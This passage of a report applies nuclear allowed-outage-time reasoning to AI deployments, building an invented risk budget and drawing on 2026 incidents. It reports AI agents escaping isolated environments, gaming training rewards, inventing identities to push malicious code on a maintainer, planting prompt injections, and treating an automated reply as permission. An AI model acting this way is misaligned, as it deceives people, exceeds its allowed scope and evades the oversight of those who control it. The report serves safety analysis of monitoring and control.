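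The company had also frozen all changes to these environments for about a month in April, because staff were creating them faster than they could check them. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and returned the flagged environments to use only after fixing them. Under the new checks, reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, and a flawed environment stayed in use for longer than it should have.

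A model keeps what it learned in a faulty training environment after the environment is gone, whereas a completed diesel generator outage has no lasting effect on the plant. In February Anthropic noticed signs that a model was learning to game its rewards. It changed the environments, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. If it had only changed the environments, the added risk would have remained.

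In these accounts, the closest thing to a limit set in advance applied to staff. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its former job. Most teams had met them by early summer. A developer could do the same for a weakened safeguard by writing down, before the work begins, the conditions for returning to normal operation.

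OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days in September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. A model in training had found a way onto the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also tested its upgraded monitoring on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident and concluded that it could have warned staff about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the models breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own test, but it illustrates how strongly monitoring affects how long a dangerous configuration can go unnoticed, given that Anthropic's open connection had lasted for months.

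### What current safety policies limit

Developers' policies mostly depend on what a model can do and what evidence supports its safety, not on how long a risk lasts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bars the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

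In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this and the Hugging Face incident as signs of growing risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its safety framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

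OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, deals with updates more directly. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run a lighter set of tests when it releases an updated model. When it accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might fail.

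OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It can skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Comparing with the last update is useful because it appears to count several small changes together. But six months is only the interval between reviews, and the framework sets no maximum time for running with a weakened safeguard and no cumulative limit on the risk from repeated changes.

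OpenAI's policy now applies staged release to internal use as well. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages: research in a sandbox, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own behaviour and system-level controls as access widens. At each stage it asks whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access, which is close to assessing a configuration.

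Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes goals for preventing dangerous use of its models, both within the company and by customers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older overview from the model evaluation organisation METR, found that developers' policies covered when to test a model and when to halt its development. Neither document sets a limit on how long staff may operate with a known weakness.

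### Waiting periods

The first explicit time limits for new models appeared in late 2026, but they set minimum waits rather than maximum periods of increased risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law requiring developers to wait before using a new model to build its successor. Anthropic has already begun a shorter wait, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes as experimental. Amodei compares the wait to a reactor's control rod because it should keep the automation of AI research from accelerating without human oversight. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company's voluntary measures are not permanent commitments.

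Others have suggested different versions of the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes applying it to almost all internal use. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes requiring developers to release the model to the public during the wait.

| Source | Minimum wait | What the developer may not do | Exceptions or conditions |
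|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own practice | 14 days | Use the new model to research the next one's capabilities | Experimental |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Use a much more capable model to advance the next ones | Safety work may continue; an agency could extend the wait |
| annawang | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | Use the model internally for anything beyond safety testing | Further training may continue; an auditor could permit emergency use |
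| Patel | 90 days | Use the model to build its successor | The model must be in public use |

A nuclear time limit requires staff to finish a repair or shut the plant down, while a waiting period prevents a developer from widening a model's use too soon. A waiting period suits the time just after an update, when the developer knows little about the model's behaviour. Operators similarly wait to rely on a repaired diesel generator until it passes a test, but a waiting period of fixed length can end without anyone having learned much about the model. annawang notes that a developer could wait for a condition instead of a date, and that more capable models may need longer tests because some problems appear only in long tasks or among groups of agents.

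annawang's version also specifies exactly which model is waiting. The developer gives an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model, and the clock starts then. That fixes the model version but not its tools, users or safeguards, so a model could complete its wait in a sandbox and then receive permissions that nobody had tested.

Patel's amendment would give developers evidence from many more users and situations, but it would also expose the public when developers know least. That could be a worthwhile trade-off for a minor update. For a model with a new ability to attack computer systems, however, the delay would limit its use in AI research without reducing the hazard to everyone else.

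None of these waits would reverse a capability jump. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay gives the company time to improve security and alignment, but the hazard will still rise when the model arrives. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Amodei's position depends on the belief that careful operation and moderate caution can reduce AI risk to an acceptable level. If that belief is wrong for much more capable models, the baseline risk would still be too high even if every safeguard were restored on time.

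Amodei's proposed law therefore includes a separate rule for capability. Regulators could block the training or use of a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety had improved to match. He leaves a qualified agency to set the thresholds, which would require a way to judge whether a new model's safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* expresses doubt that arguments for a model's safety can yet be as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not foresee.

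## Building a temporary-risk budget for an AI deployment

None of the AI safety policies described so far limits how long a developer may run a system with a weakened safeguard, or how much risk repeated changes may add in a year. A budget could limit both. To set one, a developer would need to estimate how often its system causes serious harm, and researchers disagree about how much to rely on such estimates.

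### Proposals for numerical limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on risk from the limits on capability that developers mostly use. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, that requires the developer to add safeguards once a model has it. A risk threshold is the highest likelihood allowed for a harm of a given severity. As an example with invented numbers, a risk threshold might let a model raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack that does $1 billion in damage by at most 0.1 percentage points.

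In principle they prefer risk thresholds, because a capable model is not necessarily dangerous and because a common unit, such as expected deaths, makes different dangers comparable. But they consider current risk estimates too unreliable to settle a decision alone. They recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. An estimate above the risk threshold could still, for example, oblige the company to notify its board or run more tests.

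A numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or that companies ask separate assessors to estimate each step towards a harm, so that nobody can easily influence the overall estimate.

They also propose counting harm over 12 months and measuring the increase that AI causes in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. They leave open what baseline the increase should be measured against. If the baseline included the systems that competitors are expected to release, each company could excuse a reckless release by pointing to the reckless releases it expects from its rivals.

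Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a way to produce the estimates. Assessors start from a feature of the AI system, such as its internet access, and trace the steps by which it could lead to harm. They then estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

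The assessors place the result in one of nine likelihood levels, ranging from odds of 1:10 or better to odds beyond one in a trillion. They place the harm in one of six severity levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad levels because an exact probability would suggest a precision that nobody has. They also require assessors to record their evidence and assumptions. The overall result is the highest risk level among the scenarios, not a sum. If a developer made twenty changes in a year and each rated a 4, the overall result would still be 4.

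In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious proposal, that developers of safety-critical AI should provide a quantitative safety guarantee. Their approach needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then checks the system against both and produces either a proof that it meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. They argue that testing cannot provide such a guarantee, because testers may miss a flaw. For example, users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

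Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accurate world models and precise specifications are hard to create. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) deals with the verifier, which would estimate the probability of harm by using many possible theories of the world, each weighted by how well it fits the data.

One part of their proposal resembles an allowed outage time. A developer could deploy a verified system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again, shut down or move to a safe mode. They also show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When n × ε is small, the probability of failure is therefore at most about n × ε, the same product of rate and duration as in the nuclear limits. With ε at one in a million and 10,000 steps, that is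 about 1 per cent.

None of these three proposals sets a limit on temporary increases in risk, so the budget below was constructed for this report by applying the nuclear limits to an invented AI deployment.

### Four limits for an invented deployment

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that maintains software for its customers. The company counts an incident as severe if the agent causes at least $10 million of damage. For any change to the deployment,

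added risk = sum of (incident rate in each configuration − baseline rate) × time in that configuration.

The rates are in severe incidents per year. A small result is approximately the probability that the change causes a severe incident. The baseline rate is 1E-3 per year, and the company sets four limits.

| Limit | Invented value | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk per change | 1E-4 | One change that uses a large share of the year's allowance |
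| Ceiling on the total rate | 5E-2 a year | A very dangerous configuration that staff excuse because it is brief |
| Maximum duration | 30 days | A long exposure that depends on a low estimate |
| Added risk per year | 1E-3 | Many changes that each meet the first limit |

Under the yearly limit, temporary changes can at most double the expected number of severe incidents. The ceiling is 50 times the baseline, the same ratio as at the invented nuclear plant. Without a ceiling, the first limit would let the company run the deployment for 53 minutes at a rate of one severe incident a year.

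The company now gives its agent a tool for changing customers' live databases. At first the monitor checks only some of the tool's actions, and the total incident rate rises by 1.9E-2 to 2E-2 a year. The change therefore reaches its limit after 1E-4 / 1.9E-2 = 0.0053 years, or 1.9 days. If better monitoring held the rate at 4E-3, the change could last 12 days.

| Monitoring of the new tool | Total rate (per year) | Increase (per year) | Time to add 1E-4 | Time allowed |
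|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1E-1 | 9.9E-2 | 9 hours | None, because the rate is above the ceiling |
| Partial | 2E-2 | 1.9E-2 | 1.9 days | 1.9 days |
| Better | 4E-3 | 3E-3 | 12 days | 12 days |
| Full | 1.5E-3 | 5E-4 | 73 days | 30 days |

The company could also start with fewer customers. If the added risk is proportional to their number, a five-day pilot under partial monitoring with a tenth of the customers adds 2.6E-5. The remaining 7.4E-5 of the budget then covers 1.4 days with all customers under the same monitoring. This saving disappears if a single malicious customer, or one mistake in a system that all customers share, could do the full damage.

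Twenty changes a year that each used the full 1E-4 would add 2E-3, twice the yearly limit. The company would have to stop after ten changes or keep the average across all twenty to 5E-5. It would need to keep a running total and check it before each change, whereas nuclear plants add up the risk of their extensions afterwards.

When a change reaches its limit, the company must withdraw the tool or bring the rate back to baseline. If it wants to keep the tool with full monitoring, the increase of 5E-4 a year becomes permanent and needs a separate limit, as a lasting change at a nuclear plant does. Without that limit, the company could treat the higher rate as the baseline for its next change. Twenty such tools would raise the rate from 1E-3 to 1.1E-2 a year without any of them exceeding its temporary budget.

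Some harm appears only after the change has ended. If the agent leaks a password on the first day and a thief uses it a month later, withdrawing the agent in between does not prevent the harm. The added risk must therefore include every incident that begins during the change, whenever the damage occurs. Koessler and colleagues point out that even a 12-month count could miss a biological weapon that takes years to develop.

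The budget also depends on accurate estimates of the rates. If the tool's added rate under partial monitoring were ten times the estimate, 1.9 days would add 1E-3, which is the whole year's allowance and as much risk as a year of normal operation. The total rate would be almost four times the ceiling without anyone knowing. As at a nuclear plant, the 30-day maximum protects against such errors only when the estimated rate is low. With full monitoring and a tenfold error, 30 days would add 4.1E-4 instead of 4.1E-5. Without the maximum, the company could continue for 73 days and add 1E-3.

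Given this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues would not want the estimate alone to determine the decision. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the company could require a review by someone outside the product team. It could enforce the maximum duration strictly, since checking it requires only a calendar.

The limits' values are also hard to justify. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators mostly copy limits from other industries or jurisdictions, yet the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1E-6 to 1E-11 a year. Some regulators are also much stricter about larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit falls by a factor of 100 for every tenfold increase in deaths. If the company followed that pattern, it would limit the added risk of a $100 million incident to 1E-6 per change.

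### How much experience a low rate requires

The company might hope to learn its incident rate from experience. If a severe incident has probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 0.05, because any higher value would have produced at least one incident more than 95 per cent of the time. For small p,

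(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

To support a claim that a one-week rollout has at most a 1E-4 probability of causing a severe incident, the company would need about 30,000 comparable weeks without one, or 577 years for a single deployment. After 20 one-week rollouts without a severe incident, the company could claim only that the probability is at most about 14 per cent per rollout, which is about 1,400 times the limit. If one severe incident occurred, the company would need about 47,000 weeks in total to support the 1E-4 claim.

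Observing 30,000 customers for one week would not solve the problem, because the trials would not be independent. The customers all use the same model, so one flaw could affect thousands of them at once, or none of them until a particular date. The trials also stop being comparable when the company changes the model, its tools or its users.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because a vehicle that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering the distance without one. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that their conclusion also depends on conditions staying the same, and other drivers might behave more aggressively once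 they are used to autonomous vehicles.

### Using data on the parts of a system

Nuclear analysts would face the same problem if they relied on counting accidents. At the invented plant, the frequency of core damage after a loss of grid power is 4.2E-6 a year. To support that figure from accident counts alone, analysts would need about 700,000 reactor-years without such an accident.

Probabilistic risk assessment avoids this by using data on components, which fail much more often than whole plants do. Suppose 100 similar plants each test two diesels every month. At a failure probability of 0.02, their 2,400 tests a year produce about 48 failures, and together the plants lose grid power about three times a year. Within a few years, engineers can estimate the diesel failure probability and the frequency of grid loss fairly well. Multiplying these figures along the event tree gives a credible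 result if the tree correctly describes how the failures combine. The probability of a shared failure is the hardest to estimate because, at 0.001 per test of a pair, the 100 plants would see only about one a year.

Wisakanto and colleagues explain why this method is hard to apply to an AI model. Engineers can divide a power system into generators, transformers and breakers, but they cannot easily divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Further training can also change how the model makes decisions, and the model may fail in ways that no one has diagrammed. They compare the model to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

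A developer can still divide up the deployment around the model. Suppose that with the new tool, the agent attempts a seriously harmful action 10 times a year. The monitor misses 3 per cent of the attempts, and the permission controls fail to stop 1 per cent of those it misses. The added incident rate is then

10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 3E-3 a year,

the figure used above for better monitoring. With partial monitoring that missed 19 per cent of attempts, it would be 1.9E-2. The company can test these parts much faster than the whole. By the 3/n rule, 100 staged attempts without a miss would support a 3 per cent miss rate for the monitor, and 300 without a failure would support 1 per cent for the controls.

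The multiplication assumes no common-cause failure, but a model that disguises its actions well might defeat both safeguards. If half of the attempts that the monitor missed also got past the controls, the added rate would be 0.15 a year, 50 times as high, and the change would reach its limit in under six hours. Testing the two safeguards separately would not reveal this shared weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several different models to detect malicious inputs, but their calculation of the benefit also assumes that the detectors fail independently.

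To use component data as nuclear plants do, AI developers would have to agree on what counts as a safeguard failure and pool their records. They would also need to test safeguards in combination, against the model they are meant to contain. For each new version, they would have to repeat the tests or show that the old results still apply. Even then, the results could be too optimistic, because failing to bring out a dangerous ability in testing does not show that the model lacks it, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out.

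Governments would also have to supply some of the data. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. They recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which happen often enough to be counted.

### What 122 test runs measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a count of such near misses in its August 2026 *Incident Report*, which covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge. Agents based on seven models worked with open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's approval.

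In the most serious case, an agent based on Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several identities it had invented to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. AISI found no real-world harm from the attempt.

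Ten runs out of 122 is 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate would probably be between about 4 and 15 per cent. But the rate differed greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% (upper bound about 7%) |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

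The 8 per cent therefore depends on how often AISI tested each model. If each model's rate had stayed the same, 122 runs with Mythos 5 would have included about 26 with unsanctioned actions, and 122 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol only three or four.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left behind accounts and instructions, and later agents found and used them. According to AISI, most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity, so the nine runs with Mythos 5 are weaker evidence than nine unrelated runs would be. A mistake in some prompts also misled agents into believing they could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts too.

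To turn a share of runs into a yearly rate, a developer would need to know how many comparable runs happen in a year. In ordinary use, the classifiers are on and most tasks are not difficult hacking challenges. AISI writes that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts".

The figure also counts attempts, not severe incidents. In the new tool's calculation, it could help estimate the 10 harmful attempts a year, but not the chance that the monitor or the controls would miss them. Even if the runs were independent, zero cases of harm in 122 runs would only support an upper bound of about 2.5 per cent on the chance of harm per run, which is about 250 times the invented limit of 1E-4. Among the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, the upper bound on the share that would cause harm is 26 per cent. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several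 cases.

The test is more useful for deciding which configurations to restrict. In the test, harmful attempts by Mythos 5 were not rare when the task was hard, the internet was open and the classifiers were off. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as the models improved. Under a budget, the new model would have counted as a new configuration and needed its own estimate.

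The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the 28th, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. A budget that counted only that hour would have missed nearly all of the exposure, so the count has to start when the risk rises, even if nobody notices until later.

### A version with ordered levels

A developer that cannot defend a figure such as 1E-4 can still rank its configurations from safer to more dangerous, much as nuclear plants do during refuelling outages. Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators combine two thresholds to create three tiers of risk: acceptable, acceptable with specific precautions, and unacceptable. The thresholds can be qualitative, although Koessler and colleagues find that regulators very rarely use that kind.

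A change must not rank as less risky just because it is brief. Wisakanto and colleagues rate the likelihood of harm over a chosen time frame. With the new tool under partial monitoring, the invented company's agent has about a 1 in 50 chance of causing a severe incident over a year, but only about 1 in 10,000 over 1.9 days. If the assessors used the shorter period, the company could lower its rating by dividing the work into short pieces. The assessors should instead rate each configuration as if it would last a year, and limit its duration separately.

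One way to do this is to base the levels on how many safeguards would have to fail before the agent could cause severe harm. The time limits below are again invented.

| Level | Safeguards in force | Longest single period | Total days a year | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All planned safeguards, tested with this model version and its tools | No limit | No limit | Product team |
| 2 | At least two tested safeguards that work in different ways | 14 days | 60 | Head of safety |
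| 3 | One tested safeguard, with a person watching the agent live | 2 days | 10 | Senior manager outside the product team |
| 4 | No tested safeguard, or no quick way to withdraw the change | Not allowed | None | Nobody |

Under partial monitoring, only the permission controls cover everything the new tool can do, so the configuration is at level 3 and may last two days. Extending the monitoring to every action moves it to level 2. The yearly totals replace the sum of added risk. Twenty changes with two days each at level 3 would take 40 days, but the yearly total for level 3 allows only five such changes, so the company would have to improve the monitoring before making the other fifteen.

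Assessors must rate the whole configuration, because two changes that are each rated level 2 may together leave only one safeguard. If assessors disagree, they can adopt the highest rating that someone can justify, as Wisakanto and colleagues do. The company also needs a pass mark for a "tested" safeguard, such as stopping at least 97 of 100 staged attempts. Otherwise, staff could give a configuration a lower rating by counting a weak safeguard.

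The levels are easier to check than probabilities, but they can't show whether 14 days at level 2 is riskier than two days at level 3, or how much a third safeguard would help. They also don't account for common-cause failure, so two safeguards with a shared weakness would still count as level 2.

The AISI test would have been at level 4 for harm to outsiders. The classifiers were off, the internet was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, so outsiders had only their own defenses. Staff could have determined the level before the first run, without estimating how often an agent would misbehave.

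## Whether the nuclear reasoning holds for AI systems

The invented company's budget copies the nuclear limits, so it also depends on the assumptions behind them. The table lists five of these assumptions and shows how well each holds for the three kinds of change that can raise an AI system's risk.

| Premise | Safeguard switched off for a test | Update or new tool | Capability jump |
|---|---|---|---|
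| Estimates made before the change predict the risk during it | Mostly, if staff have verified the configuration | Partly | No |
| Limiting how long the change lasts limits the harm | Yes, if staff clean up afterwards | Partly, because leaked access can outlast the change | No, if someone copies the model |
| Staff can return the system to a safe state | Yes | Yes at first, but less easily once users depend on it | Only in part |
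| Someone outside the company can check the figures | Yes for the safeguards, less so for the yearly rate | Partly | Hardly |
| An allowance does not encourage people to use it up | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |

### Old estimates and new models

The NRC trusts its calculations for longer outages partly because an extension exposes the plant to the same causes of failure as before. AISI has tested how far this holds for successive AI models. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put three OpenAI models into simulated hacking challenges. In each scenario, earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Another AI model simulated the computers and people the tested model dealt with, so the tested model could not harm anyone. The researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber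 classifiers to see what the models would do without them.

The worst outcome was an unrequested supply-chain attack, in which the agent tries to slip malicious code into public software that its target uses. Typically the agent researched the person who maintained the software, wrote and tested the code, created a false identity, and asked the maintainer to accept the change. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

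The researchers wrote scenarios likely to draw out the behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary use. GPT-5.5 also faced fewer scenarios. Astra sometimes noticed flaws in the simulation and gave them as a reason to go ahead, which may explain part of the increase. But some runs ended while the agent was still trying to create an account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

One could defend the nuclear argument by saying that the kind of failure was familiar and only its frequency changed. AISI had based the test on real incidents from that summer, and had reported in July that every model it tested tried to cheat in at least some hacking evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a figure of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a budget depends on the frequency, and OpenAI's own results suggest that it changed in the opposite direction. OpenAI simulated more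 than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and counted serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the totals as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs | 4.6 times as many |
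| Serious flags in OpenAI's simulation | 13.5 per 10,000 tasks | 6.3 per 10,000 tasks | About half as many |

Both results may be right, since a model can behave better on routine work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking task. Even within OpenAI's simulation, Astra was flagged less often overall but more often for searching for credentials.

Suppose the invented company's agent runs on Sol and attempts 10 seriously harmful actions a year with the new database tool. The change may last up to 12 days under the better monitoring. If the company switches to Astra and scales the attempts by AISI's ratio, the limit falls to 2.6 days. It rises to 26 days with OpenAI's ratio. The company would have to decide which test is more like its customers' work, and either choice assumes that the monitor catches Astra as reliably as it caught Sol.

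Astra also failed in a way that the older models' records could not have revealed. In the 10 scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early testing, it asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. Each time, the same automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. A developer that relied on human approval as a safeguard would have had no reason to include this failure in its risk model.

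The wording of the task mattered too. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", complete attacks in those scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A list of tools and safeguards would have been the same in both cases.

A jump in AI capability can defeat a barrier that has always held. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Anyone relying on Sol's record would have judged the network a strong safeguard.

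The network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no security staff to respond, that some Windows protections were off, and that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

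Old estimates work best when staff switch off a safeguard without changing the model, provided that the estimates apply to the configuration in use. AISI's instructions for its July test named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack, but did not explain what they were allowed to use the internet for. OpenAI says AISI identified this omission as a possible contributing cause of the incident.

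### Harm that outlasts the change

The invented company's budget counts harm from a leaked password towards the change, even if a thief uses the password much later. But the amount of harm depends on how long the stolen access keeps working, which the time limit does not control.

Suppose that under partial monitoring the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of exposing a customer's password to an attacker. An exposed password leads to a severe incident at a rate of 0.1 a year until someone revokes it. The change lasts its full 1.9 days, so the probability that the agent exposes a password is 1.9E-3.

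| When the company revokes the password | Probability of a severe incident from it |
|---|---|
| After 7 days | 3.6E-6 |
| After 180 days | 9.4E-5 |
| Not within 10 years | 1.2E-3 |

If the company takes 180 days to find the password, this one path uses nearly all of the 1E-4 allowed for the change. Halving the length of the trial would halve the risk, but finding the password within a week would reduce it by a factor of 26.

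The last row is closer to what happens if a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, leak. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and no one can revoke the copy. Unauthorised access to a model on the developer's own computers is less serious in that the developer can end it by closing the account, although it cannot undo what outsiders have already done with the model. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that outsiders reached the restricted Mythos model through a contractor.

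Stopping the runs in AISI's July test did not remove the agents' false accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub or the prompt injections they had planted (instructions placed where other AI systems will read them). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI worked with GitHub to delete what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted.

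Reactor accidents also outlast the outages in which they begin, and contamination can remain for decades. The nuclear calculation can handle this because it counts the whole accident as soon as the core is damaged, and nobody could overlook core damage for six months. A closer parallel is a valve that a mechanic leaves in the wrong position, an error that may go unnoticed until someone needs the valve. Plants guard against such errors by testing equipment after maintenance, before relying on it again.

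An AI developer could likewise keep a change open, and count its risk against the budget, until staff have replaced every credential the agent could have used, deleted its accounts and searched its records for signs of copying. Anthropic made a search of this kind after its incidents. It scanned records of past runs for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records flagged by the scan. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is useful evidence, but Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models and might share their blind spots.

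### Withdrawing a model or a tool

An AI system has a better safe state than a reactor in one respect. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because its fuel keeps giving off heat, whereas a model does nothing when nobody is running it. This difference is clearest for a test with safeguards off, because the evaluators can stop every run and the only consequence is a delay to their results.

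Withdrawing a product is harder because people rely on it. Suppose that withdrawing the invented company's database tool would interrupt some customers' jobs halfway and add 2E-5 to the probability of a severe incident. Under partial monitoring the tool adds 5.2E-5 a day, so leaving it in place is safer only if staff can fix the monitoring within about 9 hours. If so many customers used the tool that withdrawing it added 2E-4, leaving it in place would be safer for repairs of up to 3.8 days. That is twice the company's limit of 1.9 days, so the company would have a safety argument for breaking its own limit.

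A nuclear plant's owner makes a similar comparison, but the risk of shutting down a reactor does not grow as people get used to the electricity. The company deploying an AI tool can keep the risk of withdrawing it low by limiting the number of customers during a trial and keeping the old way of working available. It could also make the tool finish or undo each job before it stops.

If the company withdraws a new model, it may have to go back to an older one, which has its own risks. OpenAI reports that Astra resists prompt injections much better than Sol, and that in workplace tests it is less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. A company that returned to Sol because of AISI's results might therefore have more of these problems in its ordinary work. Its staff would also need to check that the safeguards still worked with Sol, particularly if they had adjusted them for Astra.

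More restrictive settings can also hinder people responding to an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading US models, but their guardrails got in the way. According to Axios, it instead used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. A developer that planned to switch all its models to their strictest settings during an emergency would need to exempt defenders.

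After a capability jump, the only fully safe state is not running the model. OpenAI reports that before its release, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer, so keeping such a model inside the company is not enough. Competitors also catch up. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap persists, a developer that withdraws a dangerous model gives everyone else some months to prepare, but risk will not return to its old baseline.

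### Who can check the figures

The hypothetical company's limit of 1.9 days is only as reliable as its estimate of the incident rate, and its own employees make that estimate while the company wants to sell the tool. A nuclear plant's owner has a similar conflict of interest, which is one reason the NRC checks the owner's work.

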